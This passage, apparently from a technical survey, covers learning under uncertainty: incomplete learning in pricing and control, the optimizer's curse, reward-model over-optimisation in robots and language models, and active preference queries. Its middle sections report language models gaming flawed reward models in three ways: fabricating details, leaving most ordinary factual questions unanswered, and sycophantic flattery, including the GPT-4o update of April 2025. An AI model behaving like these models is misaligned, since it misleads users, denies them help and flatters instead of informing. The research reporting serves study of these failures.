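The required distance from the average price shrinks as more customers arrive but never reaches zero, so the seller keeps experimenting. With c at 0.1 and α at ½, for example, the seller must stay at least 0.07 away from its average price after 100 customers and at least 0.022 away after 10,000.

A larger α makes the estimates more accurate but keeps the price further from the best one. The upper bound on total lost revenue after T customers grows like T^α + T^(1−α) log T, so the best choice of α is just above ½. Total loss then grows only slightly faster than the square root of T, which is close to the best any policy can achieve in several related pricing problems. At that rate, four times as many customers would roughly double the total loss and halve the loss per customer.

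When the seller knows where the trap is, it can avoid it. In the two-curve example, Harrison and colleagues tried banning prices within a fixed distance of 1. With a distance of 0.2, the seller's total loss levelled off at about the ideal revenue from 7 customers. With a distance of 0.05, it levelled off at about 40. A better method was to charge the usual price except when the belief was within 0.3 of 2/3, and then to charge 0.5. Over 2,000 customers, this lost the revenue from only about four. Charging 1 instead of 0.5 in those cases lost the revenue from about 144, because changing the price doesn't help if the new price is also uninformative.

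A learner can also change how it uses its data and leave its actions alone. Keskin and Zeevi limit the learner's memory, estimating θ from a window of recent observations whose length adapts over time. They prove that this avoids incomplete learning without forced exploration, both when θ is fixed and when it changes slowly. In the example above, a short memory may help because, by the least-squares formula, a window of only tiny inputs gives a very noisy estimate. The noise will sooner or later move the estimate, and with it the input, away from the trap. With a person, the assistant would still be experimenting, but by accident and with less control over the size of the push.

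Keskin and Zeevi prove that acting on the best guess, without any repair, finds the truth with probability 1 if the learner can rule out the uninformative estimate from the start, for example because θ must be at least 1.5.

### When stopping early is the best plan

The stuck learners so far all ignored the value of information, but a learner that accounts for it by solving the full Bellman equation can also fail to ever find the truth. Rothschild showed this in 1974 for a seller who chooses from a finite list of prices and discounts later revenue. McLennan (1984), in *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run*, found the same when the seller can choose any price in a range. For some pairs of linear demand curves, a seller following the optimal policy has a positive probability of never discovering which curve is right.

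The two-curve example helps show why. For a seller stuck at a belief of 2/3, the most informative prices are the two ends of the range. Offering one customer a price of 0.5 lowers expected revenue from 0.5 to 0.375. If that customer buys, the belief falls to 58%, and if they refuse, it rises to 93%. But even complete certainty about the curve would raise revenue by only 0.037 per customer. Even if one test gave the seller that certainty, it would take more than three later customers to recover the lost revenue, and a real test gives much less information. A patient seller should still run the test, but one who cares little about later customers may be right not to.

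Incomplete learning is therefore not always a mistake. The optimal learner stops testing because it has calculated that another test would cost more than it is worth, whereas the greedy seller never makes that comparison. An observer may not be able to tell them apart, since each keeps charging the same price to the end.

### Where the best guess is enough

A greedy learner, one that always takes the action that looks best, also does well in many cases in the literature. Harrison and colleagues give one such case themselves, replacing the straight lines with two S-shaped demand curves that cross at a price of 0.95. As the seller's belief passes 54%, the greedy price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12, skipping the uninformative price. The seller therefore learns exponentially fast, and its total loss in simulations levels off at about the ideal revenue from 4 customers.

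*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives an exact condition for when a greedy learner can get stuck on a worse option. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the reward of the option it chose. The greedy learner finds the function in a known family of reward functions that best fits its data, then picks the option with the highest reward under that function. A "decoy" is a wrong function in the family that correctly predicts the reward of its own best option, where that option is worse than the truly best one. If the number of options and functions is finite and the family contains no decoy, the greedy learner's total loss grows only logarithmically. If there is a decoy, then for some starting data the learner has a positive probability of choosing the decoy's best option forever.

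The mistaken curve 0.64 − 0.267p is a decoy for 1.4 − 0.9p. The original pair of curves contains no decoy, and the seller stayed at a price of 1 because it acted on the average of the two. A seller who acted on the likelier curve would escape the trap, because it would always charge 0.78 or 1.33. At 0.78 the curves predict sales to 70% and 57% of customers, and at 1.33 they predict 20% and 40%, so every customer would provide evidence about which curve is right.

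Slivkins and colleagues find that decoys are normal in most families that researchers use, including linear ones. The main exception is when the circumstances of each choice vary a lot and rewards depend on them in a simple way, because the variation leads the learner to try different options even though it always picks its best guess. They also show that where the greedy method succeeds, nearly any reasonable method would, so its success in an application is evidence that the problem was easy.

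Certainty equivalence works better in linear-quadratic control. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) shows that the loss from treating an estimated model as true grows with the square of the estimation error, at least when the error is small. Halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter. An earlier method that allowed for model uncertainty had a weaker guarantee, with a bound on the loss that shrank only in proportion to the error. *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (2020) finds that when a controller learns the system while running it, adding simple random noise to the certainty-equivalent input is enough to make the loss grow over time at the optimal rate, so more sophisticated exploration cannot improve that rate. The noise is still forced exploration, so this result does not show that the controller can do without it.

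*Exploration-exploitation trade-off for continuous-time episodic reinforcement learning with linear-convex models* (Szpruch, Treetanthiploet and Zhang, 2021) shows how a controller that always acts on its best guess can stop learning. In its example, two inputs both affect the system, but the controller initially estimates that the second has no effect. The controller is penalized for using either input, so the best plan under that estimate never uses the second. It therefore gets no data on the second input, and its estimate stays at zero however many times the task repeats. The paper's remedy is to reserve some rounds of the task for exploration and act on the best guess in the others.

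Whether probing is worthwhile also depends on how much the controller learns from its ordinary actions. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares three policies for a system whose state the controller cannot see directly. The open-loop policy fixes all its actions in advance. The second policy is certainty-equivalent, and the third is the same except that it occasionally probes. Unlike in the classical problem, the strength of each reading is proportional to the action, so a small estimate leads to a small action and a weak reading.

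Their analysis uses a number q (unrelated to the seller's belief), which measures how strongly the information from certainty-equivalent actions feeds back into the next estimate. When the estimate is small, its mean square is multiplied at each step by about D² + q, where D is the fraction of the state that remains after one step of ideal control. If D² + q is below 1, the estimate shrinks towards zero, the actions shrink with it, and the controller eventually gets almost no new information. Its advantage over the open-loop policy then stops growing.

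Suppose D is 0.5 and 90% of the state would carry over from one step to the next without control. Their formulas then give three thresholds for q. Certainty equivalence has no lasting advantage over ignoring all observations while q is below 0.75, and their proof that it does have one applies only when q exceeds about 3.3. Probing has a lasting advantage once q exceeds about 0.13. Between 0.13 and 0.75, then, a controller that probes keeps gaining from feedback, while one that trusts its best guess does not. At still lower values of q, no policy gains much, because observations are too weak to make up for what the controller loses by getting them. The probing controller adds a fixed extra push when its estimate is close to zero, its uncertainty is almost as high as if it had never observed anything, and it has not probed recently.

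### The song a recommender never plays

A music recommender that wrongly concludes that a listener dislikes jazz is much like the controller that never uses its second input. Suppose the listener would enjoy 80% of jazz tracks and 60% of pop tracks. The recommender plays one of each and from then on plays whichever genre has the better record. If the listener skips the jazz track and likes the pop track, which happens with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%, jazz has a score of zero and pop will always have a higher one, so the recommender never plays jazz again. The listener then enjoys about 60% of the tracks, as the recommender predicts. A company that measured only how well the system predicts reactions to the tracks it plays would find nothing wrong.

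More trials at the beginning make this accident rarer, but they are a weaker safeguard than they appear. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studies customers who choose in turn between two products after reading all earlier reviews. Customers who pick the product with the better average can abandon the better product for good, and the probability of this does not fall exponentially as the number of initial reviews grows. Pessimistic customers, who mark a product down when its quality is uncertain, fail about as often, so this kind of caution would not get the recommender to play jazz again. Optimism can, because customers who mark uncertain products up keep trying those with few reviews. Banihashem and colleagues show that even a small share of sufficiently optimistic customers greatly reduces the losses. For a single listener, the equivalent would be a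 recommender that is occasionally optimistic about genres it has rarely played.

Waiting for the listener's tastes to change would be risky. Keskin and Zeevi repeated their simulation with a true value that moved slowly up and down between 2.5 and 4.5, and in 20% of runs the estimate still settled on 1. When the true value wandered at random, that share rose to 45%. A learner that has stopped taking informative actions also can't notice that the answer has changed. Varied circumstances could help, as they do in the bandit problems, but someone who uses the recommender only on the same morning commute may not provide much variety.

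All these results assume that the learner gets feedback only on the actions it takes. But a listener can also search for a jazz album or complain that the system never plays any, and either would give the recommender evidence that its own choices could not. Somebody who has never heard much jazz may not think to ask for it, though, so the recommender would still have to play some. Its records show which genres it has stopped playing, and so where a test would be informative. Slivkins and colleagues note that exploration can burden the current user mainly for the benefit of later ones, but here the listener who sits through an unwanted track may also gain from it.

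## How optimising a guessed preference does harm, and what caution does about it

A recommender that underrates jazz never plays it, so it never gets the feedback that would correct its estimate. It favours overrated tracks because it picks those with the highest estimates. Playing a disappointing track corrects one estimate, but a large catalogue contains many more overrated tracks, and a system that has stopped updating its estimates never corrects any. A recommender's choices can therefore be bad even if its estimates are right on average.

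### Why the highest score is too high

Suppose a listener would enjoy ten playlists equally. The recommender's score for each is the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Every score is right on average, but the highest of the ten is on average 1.54 too high, because the top-scoring playlist usually has an error in its favour. With three playlists, the highest score is on average 0.85 too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that people who choose by estimated value should expect disappointment even when no single estimate is biased.

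The listener in this example loses nothing, since all ten playlists are equally good. The harm starts when the recommender's scores are more accurate for some options than for others. Suppose it scores an old favourite at exactly its true value of 1, while unfamiliar playlists are worth 0 and their scores have the same random error as before. With two unfamiliar playlists, at least one outscores the favourite 29% of the time, and the average value of what the listener hears falls from 1 to 0.71. With nine, this happens 79% of the time and the average is 0.21. With 30, it happens more than 99% of the time and the average is almost 0. Searching more options makes the result worse, even though every score is right on average.

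Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with a prior distribution, which describes what the chooser expected beforehand. If the recommender's prior for the value of unfamiliar playlists has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.25, and the error variance is 1, it should multiply each unfamiliar score by 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 1) = 0.2. An unfamiliar playlist would then need a score above 5 to displace the favourite. But if the prior variance were wrongly set at 4, the recommender would multiply by 0.8, and with nine unfamiliar playlists it would still abandon the favourite 63% of the time. Ben-Haim (2019) points out in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* that it is hard in practice to know where to get these distributions.

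### Robots that plan against a learned reward

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) measures what happens when simulated robots search for plans that a learned reward model rates highly. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it.) The planner starts from a "cloned" policy, which imitates recorded behaviour. At each step it adds random noise to the cloned policy's plan to make 256 variants, simulates each for 20 steps and scores it with the reward model. It then weights each variant in proportion to exp(score ÷ λ), carries out the first action of the weighted average, and repeats. A large λ gives a gentle search that treats the variants almost equally, while a small λ gives a hard search that follows the top scorers. In the main experiments the planner used the true simulator, so wrong predictions about movement could not explain its failures.

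The tasks included two walking robots, a "cheetah" and a "hopper", and a robot arm that opens a drawer or slides a plate. For the walkers, crowd workers had compared 2,000 pairs of clips per robot, and agreed with the true ranking on 73% and 64% of pairs. For the arm, a program generated noisy comparisons, and the two authors also compared clips without knowing the true ranking. The table gives the true return, meaning the total true reward over a run:

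| Task and labels | Cloned policy | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search with the true reward | Calibrated rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, crowd | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 | 357 |
| Hopper, crowd | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 | 539 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 | 840 |
| Drawer, human | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 | 852 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 | 959 |

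Hard search with the learned reward lowered the return in all five settings. With the true reward, it beat the cloned policy everywhere except on the hopper, which tended to fall over after the planner's 20-step horizon. The reward models were between 75% and 97% accurate on comparisons held back from training, but this accuracy did not predict the losses. The model trained on human drawer labels had the highest accuracy, 97%, and the worst result, a return 76% below the cloned policy's. Under hard search the arm never opened the drawer in 20 runs, while the cloned policy opened it in all ten of its runs.

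Much of this failure seems to come from the 55 of 300 pairs that the labeller marked "can't tell". When Bakshi and Bose replaced all 300 answers with the true order, hard search opened the drawer in six of ten runs. When they used the true order for only the decided pairs, it never opened the drawer. The planner had to choose among very similar plans, so high accuracy on clear cases helped it little. In recorded runs, the arm pulled about 10 cm short of the handle.

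Held-out accuracy is also measured on different behaviour from what the planner chooses among. The drawer model with 500 synthetic labels was 88% accurate on held-out pairs, but its scores for the planner's variants had a correlation of only 0.07 with true return. On another arm task, opening a window, hard search improved the return at every label budget. So hard search can work with a learned reward, but the designer has to test that reward on the plans the search will produce.

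The calibrated rule in the table does this. It rests on a bound for the worst case:

true gain ≥ gain according to the scores − σ × s

Here σ is the spread of the scorer's errors across the variants. An error shared by all variants does no harm, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. The term s measures how far the planner's weights are from equal. It is 0 when the weights are equal and about 16 when all the weight is on one of 256 variants. The best of 256 normally distributed scores is typically 2.8 standard deviations above the average, so picking the top-scoring variant outright guarantees a gain only if the spread of the errors is less than about 0.18 times the spread of the scores.

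Bakshi and Bose prove which weights give the best guarantee for a known σ. If the errors vary at least as much as the scores, no search can guarantee a gain, and the best choice is equal weights. To estimate σ, they compare the scorer's ranking with the true ranking on 100 pairs of the planner's own variants. If the rankings agree on half the pairs, the planner does not search. If they agree on three quarters, the estimate of σ is about 0.71 times the spread of the scores.

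The calibrated planner succeeded in every drawer and plate run, and with synthetic labels it kept 94% and 86% of the cloned policy's return. It limited the damage, but copying the recorded behaviour would still have been better on these tasks. It also needed the true ranking, which a real robot would not have. When one author ranked the 100 pairs for a scorer trained on that author's labels, the drawer opened in five of ten runs, compared with ten of ten using the other author's rankings. A person who shares the scorer's mistakes can't detect them. The main tests are small, with about ten runs in most settings and human labels from only two people.

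### Over-optimised language models

Language models trained on human feedback face the same problem, with answers in place of plans. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it in 2023 by training a reward model to imitate a stronger "gold" one, which stood in for the truth. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, summarises their finding that optimising against the imperfect model can eventually lower the gold score. One way to optimise is to generate n answers and return the one with the highest reward. For this method, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives their formula, which with its constants combined is

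true quality = q₀ + a√(log n) − b log n

Quality rises, peaks when √(log n) equals a/(2b), and then falls. Training directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, produces a similar pattern, sometimes within the first pass through the data.

Wang, Du and colleagues found a milder outcome in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (October 2026). They trained small language models against learned reward models and scored the results with two stronger reward models. The stronger models' scores did not support between 41% and 66% of the apparent improvement, but true quality levelled off instead of collapsing. The researchers attribute the levelling off to a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

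Even so, the training did harm that did not show in the average score. Two of their reward models were equally accurate, at about 80%, but one gave too much reward for confident detail and the other for signs of diligence. Language models trained against the first reward model invented details about nonexistent studies, towns and companies in 97% to 100% of tests. Those trained against the second left 67% or 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, depending on the starting model, usually telling the user how to look up the answer. A reward model's accuracy is therefore not enough to predict which of its mistakes an optimiser will exploit. Training can also fail more abruptly. In one case described in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had learned to favour apologies, and the language model apologised persistently until training collapsed.

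### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A well-known case is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had made several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

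OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, and the users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway. The trial measured ratings, preferences and usage, so it missed some of the same problems as the training signal. The author who ranked plans for a scorer trained on that author's own labels had a similar problem. In an earlier statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

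The case fits the broad diagnosis that training pushes a model towards a signal that only partly tracks what people need. It fits the optimizer's curse less well. Random errors average out with more ratings, but if people tend to reward agreement, more ratings only measure that tendency more precisely. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not separate the effects of the ratings from those of the other changes.

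In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show how optimisation enlarges such a bias. In their idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(k × reward), where k is the strength of optimisation, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time, and the reward for agreeing is 1 higher than the reward for correcting it. Training with k = 1 raises the rate of agreement to 54%, and with k = 3 to 90%. They also scored answers with public reward models, which gave agreement a higher average reward than correction on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts that contained a mistaken belief. Picking the highest-reward answer from a larger sample increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

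### What the cautious methods assume

The usual safeguard in language models is a penalty for departing from familiar behaviour. Training maximises

expected reward − c × KL(new model, reference model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's distribution of answers is from the reference model's, and c sets the weight of the penalty. This assumes that the reference behaviour is acceptable and that the reward model is most reliable close to it. The penalty limits how far a bias can grow but doesn't remove it. In Shapira and colleagues' model, k is simply 1 ÷ c, so a heavier penalty slows the drift towards agreement without reversing it. They also derive the smallest change to the reward that stops the drift, which is to subtract just enough from answers that endorse a false belief. That requires a reliable way to detect such answers.

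Another approach is to keep several plausible reward functions and judge each action by a pessimistic value, such as the lowest of them or their average minus one standard deviation. This works only if the plausible rewards disagree where they are wrong. Bakshi and Bose trained five scorers on the same labels and used their average score minus one standard deviation. With synthetic drawer labels, this raised the return under hard search from 504 to 801, but with human labels the arm still opened the drawer in only one of ten runs. Scorers trained on the same data share mistakes, and in their tests the scorers' disagreement understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8.

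Pessimism can also rule out good options. Suppose a taxi's usual road is worth 1 to any passenger, while a scenic road is worth 5 to some and 0 to others. A taxi that compares worst cases takes the usual road, because 1 is more than 0. A taxi could instead minimise its largest possible regret, which is the gap between the value of the road it takes and the value of the best road for that passenger. The largest regret is 4 for the usual road and 1 for the scenic road, so this taxi takes the scenic road. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) develops a regret-based method for language models. Both rules still depend on which rewards the designer counts as plausible.

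Inverse reward design derives that set from the goal the designer wrote down. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a stated reward as evidence about what the designer wants, interpreted in the light of the situations the designer had in mind. Their model is

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward the robot would earn in training by following the stated one)

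This is the noisily rational choice model again, but with a designer choosing a reward function instead of a passenger choosing a road. In the paper's example, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass, but forgets that the robot might meet lava. Since the training map has no lava, rewards that penalise lava explain the designer's choice as well as rewards that ignore it. Similarly, setting the price at 1 gave no information about which of the two demand curves was correct.

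The robot then has to act on this uncertainty. Suppose a square of lava could be worth anything from −10 to +10, with an average of 0, and crossing it saves time worth 2. A robot that maximises expected reward will cross, because it in effect plans with the average reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the worst case instead, which is −8 for crossing, so their robot goes round. They have to compare each path with a reference, because the worst case otherwise depends on where the designer happened to put zero. With the starting position as the reference, the robot tries to stay put when it is very unsure.

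In simulated grid worlds, the robot avoided lava much more often than one that took the stated reward literally, even when the designer had given it no label for lava. The method assumes that the robot knows what the designer was picturing, that the range of possible rewards includes something close to the true one, and that the designer's errors are simple and not systematic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. They expected the key improvement to come from asking the designer follow-up questions, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines the cautious planner with such questions.

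### When caution switches the controller off

The walking assistant shows what happens if a system becomes cautious and never asks. Its cautious push was m ÷ (m² + P), which shrinks as the uncertainty P grows, and a weaker push produces weaker evidence. Suppose the estimate m is 0.1, P is 1, and drift in the person's attitude adds 0.05 to the variance each day. The assistant pushes with a strength of 0.099. The response lowers the variance to 0.99, and the drift raises it to 1.04. If the estimate has not moved, the next push is only 0.095. By the formulas for the push and the update, one response to a cautious push cannot lower the variance by more than m², here 0.01. While the estimate stays that small, the variance keeps growing, because drift adds more each day than the response removes.

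Control engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon, and Wittenmark (1971) wrote a report on it, *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control*. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* shows that when uncertainty is high, a cautious controller may hardly act even if the system is far from its target. Ritschel teaches that turn-off usually occurs when the input or its estimated effect is small, and recommends cautious control only for systems whose parameters hardly change. In *Dual control and prevention of the turn-off phenomenon*, Mookerjee, Bar-Shalom and Molusis (1985) tested cautious control on a simplified model of helicopter vibration. It turned off in many instances, but their dual controller did not.

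Pessimistic planning can stall too, as it did for the pessimistic customers who abandoned the better product. A stalled system may look considerate to the person, because it makes few suggestions and rarely annoys them.

Many practical dual controllers therefore start with a cautious controller and add probing, as *Adaptive dual control* (2002) describes. One simple method in Ritschel's lecture sets a minimum size for the input. If the cautious controller chooses a smaller input, the method raises it to the minimum and keeps its direction. This restores some learning, but the minimum doesn't depend on how much is left to learn, so a person could receive the same nudge every evening long after it had stopped being useful.

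Choosing where to collect evidence can help more. Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 drawer labels on plans that the planner had produced. Hard search then returned 834 instead of 504, and with the pessimistic five-scorer average it returned 975, which beat the cloned policy's 898. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes work in which repeatedly retraining a language model's reward model on new human feedback slowed over-optimisation, but with smaller gains each time. Collecting the drawer labels also did no harm because the robot's mistakes happened in a simulator, whereas a household robot that collected labels by trying out its plans would make those mistakes in someone's home.

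## Choosing which question to ask

A household robot could avoid some of those mistakes by showing its owner two plans on a screen and asking which is better before it carries out either. A question like this, put to a person to learn what they want, is called a query. The robot can generate thousands of them, but the owner may have patience for only ten or twenty, and some would teach the robot far more than others. Active preference learning is a family of methods for picking the useful ones. Most versions run the same loop:

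1. Start with a belief state over the preference parameter θ.
2. Generate candidate queries, usually pairs of options.
3. Score each query by how much its answer would be likely to reveal about θ.
4. Put the query with the highest score to the person.
5. Update the belief with Bayes' rule, and return to step 2.

The loop optimizes only the next question, because finding the best whole sequence is computationally intractable. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) shows that if the machine picks from a finite list and sampling errors are negligible, three times as many questions chosen this way collect at least 95% of the information that the best sequence would.

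### Two ways to score a query

An early favourite was volume removal, which picks the query whose answer should remove the most probability from the belief. When a person picks option A, Bayesian updating lowers the belief's total from 1 to P(A), the machine's overall probability of that answer, before rescaling it. The answer has therefore removed 1 − P(A). Averaging over both answers gives

expected removal = P(A) × (1 − P(A)) + P(B) × (1 − P(B)) = 1 − P(A)² − P(B)²

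This score reaches its maximum of ½ when the machine thinks both answers equally likely. It is low when the answer is already clear and there is little point in asking. But the score is the same whether the answer is hard to predict because the machine doesn't know what the person wants or because the person can't tell the options apart.

Bıyık and colleagues prove that a pair of identical options gets the highest possible score under volume removal. In their example, a robot needs to learn a person's preferred speed, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second. Volume removal splits the range in half by offering a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, which a person could not tell apart. They argue that the method works in practice only because the computer's search usually stops at some other query before it finds the highest-scoring one, which is useless.

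Their alternative is expected information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − the average over θ of H(answer | θ)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certainty. H(answer) is the machine's uncertainty about what the person will choose. The term it subtracts is the uncertainty that would remain if the machine already knew θ, because people choose noisily. A query therefore scores well only if the machine can't predict the answer and the person can give it confidently. Identical options score zero. The calculation takes about as much computing as volume removal.

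### What a stark contrast is worth

Take the taxi's choice between a smooth slow road and a bumpy fast one again, with a passenger who is equally likely to want a smooth ride (θ = 1) or an early arrival (θ = −1). The passenger picks the smooth road with probability

σ(βθd) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−βθd))

where d measures how strongly the two roads differ and β is the passenger's consistency, as before.

| Contrast, βd | Chance that the passenger picks the road that suits them | Probability removed | Information gain | Belief in the type that the answer points to |
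|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical roads) | 50% | 0.5 | 0 bits | 50% |
| 1 (mild) | 73% | 0.5 | 0.16 bits | 73% |
| 3 (stark) | 95% | 0.5 | 0.72 bits | 95% |

Volume removal doesn't distinguish between these three queries, but information gain is much higher for the stark one. Even eight mild questions in a row are a poor substitute for it, yielding only 0.71 bits in total because many of the answers contradict each other.

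So a machine designed to learn quickly will look for extreme options. If it only describes them, they do no harm and may even make the question easier to answer. But if the passenger has to experience both roads before choosing, at least one ride will suit them badly, and the more informative the pair is, the worse that ride will probably be.

More contrast also stops helping at some point. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) argue that people answer unreliably when two options are nearly identical and also when they are too different to have much common ground for comparison. In their model, the noise in a person's judgement of an option grows with the square of its distance from the person's ideal. Suppose somebody's ideal room temperature is either 19 or 21 degrees, and the noise is such that they choose correctly between those two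 95% of the time. By the model's formula, they would choose correctly only 70% of the time between 19.9 and 20.1 degrees, and also 70% of the time between 10 and 30. The information gain falls from 0.72 bits for the first question to 0.11 for each of the other two.

Nadagouda and colleagues tested query selection under this model on synthetic data, on a simulated robot and on the recorded judgements of one person who had compared text summaries. On the summaries, their shortcut predicted that person's preferences about as well as a full search through the available pairs, and took much less time. The tests show that the method works for choosing queries, but not that people's reliability declines as the model assumes.

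### From simulated cars to real participants

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) extended volume removal to robots whose possible movements form a continuous range. The program used an optimiser to generate each pair of movements instead of choosing from a list. Sadigh's thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), includes this work and describes the tests in detail. The program had to learn how much weight a person gives to five features of driving: staying away from the road's edge, keeping to a lane, speed, heading, and distance from another car.

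The first test used a simulated user whose true weights were known. After 200 questions, the program's belief had settled close to those weights. The method learned faster than one that chose questions without considering what they would reveal. It also beat one that searched a fixed list of questions, but that advantage disappeared when the program could pick differences between features directly, without finding movements that produced them.

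Real people then answered ten questions each. They tended to prefer driving based on their learned weights to driving based on altered weights. But most of them ended up with very similar weights, so the study did not show that the method could distinguish one person's preferences from another's. Sadigh attributes the similarity to the choice of features and the simulator. The method also started from the same reference belief for everyone, and ten answers may have been too few to change it much.

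Bıyık and colleagues compared the two scores. In tests with 100 simulated users on each of four tasks, learning was faster with information gain than with volume removal, and there were fewer wrong answers. Fifteen people then answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm reaching past obstacles. On each task, they answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question.

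Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks. For the car and the tosser, they also reported less often that they couldn't tell the options apart, and they preferred the final behaviour learned through information gain. The groups were small, and each participant had ranked the features in advance to make their answers more consistent, so ordinary users would probably answer less consistently.

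Bıyık and colleagues also let simulated users answer "about equal", which reduced the number of wrong answers. Under their model of that option, a passenger facing the mild pair of roads would pick the wrong one 12% of the time instead of 27%, and would answer "about equal" 38% of the time. The expected information would rise slightly, from 0.16 to 0.18 bits, even though the "about equal" answers reveal nothing about the passenger's type.

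### Questions that make sense to the person answering

An informative question can still give a person the wrong idea of what the machine knows. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, describe a robot that has learned where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. Its most informative question may offer two movements that differ in height, one of which fails to stack the dishes. Somebody watching would conclude that the robot hasn't learned where to stack them. In simulations and studies with people, questions chosen only for information revealed no more about what the robot had learned than random questions did. Habibian and colleagues had robots choose informative questions that also reveal what they currently know, and these robots learned as quickly as those that optimised only for information.

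A related problem appears late in learning. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) points out that information gain then favours options that the current estimate rates as equally good, whether or not they are good. The machine's estimate keeps improving, but the behaviour it shows doesn't, so users think they are making no progress.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that tells the person what its question is about. The robot first learns from demonstrations, in which people usually attend to some features and neglect others. Somebody showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the coffee well away from the laptop but give little thought to how close it passes to other people. A standard method would treat this as evidence that the distance to people doesn't matter, and would use its first questions to correct the mistake.

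The robot instead sorts the features using the variation in the demonstrations and a language model's judgement of which are relevant to the task. It keeps its belief about features the person taught well, discards what it inferred about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. When it then chooses pairs by information gain, it picks ones that differ in the neglected features. The robot also tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks them to concentrate on those.

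In simulation, the corrected belief beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study where people answered ten questions per task, the corrected belief and the explanation each significantly improved what the robot learned, and each made the other more effective. But the explanation carries a risk, because the robot interprets the answer as if the person had ignored everything else. Somebody who rejects a movement because it passes too near the laptop would mislead the robot about the distance to people.

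When real people answer, a method can typically ask only ten questions. *CRED* (2026) asked six per task in its study, and participants found its questions easier to evaluate and less mentally demanding. Simulated users can answer any number of questions, but a method that needs hundreds of answers may be of little use with real people.

This matters most for assistive devices such as exoskeletons, where the person has to try each setting before judging it. A setting's effects on the wearer's body are unknown in advance, so a pair of settings that looks informative may turn out not to be. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) therefore learn how settings affect the wearer and how the wearer values those effects at the same time. They score a trial by how much it would reduce uncertainty about other comparisons that are still undecided.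 The wearer compares each new setting with the previous one, so each question needs only one new trial.

With simulated users, this method needed 413 questions, compared with 563 for ordinary information gain and 958 for random choice. In the test with the most kinds of effect to learn, ordinary information gain did worse than random choice. Park and Collins use a figure of two minutes per trial when modelling how wearers adapt. At that rate, 413 questions would still take almost 14 hours.

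### Choosing comparisons for language models

With language models, a query is usually a pair of answers to the same prompt. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) surveys methods that choose pairs based on the model's uncertainty, the variety of their prompts, or how strongly they would affect training. It also raises the question of how to divide a limited number of queries among different kinds of people, which doesn't come up with one user and one robot.

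The best query depends on what the machine will do with the answer. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared several selection methods and added two that favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, because earlier work had found that clear contrasts make good training examples. The machine can often already guess the answer for such pairs, so information gain might rank them low. The system produced models as good as or better than those trained on fixed datasets, with as little as one sixth of the annotated comparisons.

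### When the person gives a wrong answer

People misread questions, press the wrong button and misjudge choices between similar options. A Bayesian learner can recover from an occasional wrong answer if its model of human choice allows for mistakes. When the taxi's passenger answers the stark question incorrectly, the probability assigned to their true type falls from 50% to 5%, and two correct answers then raise it to 95%.

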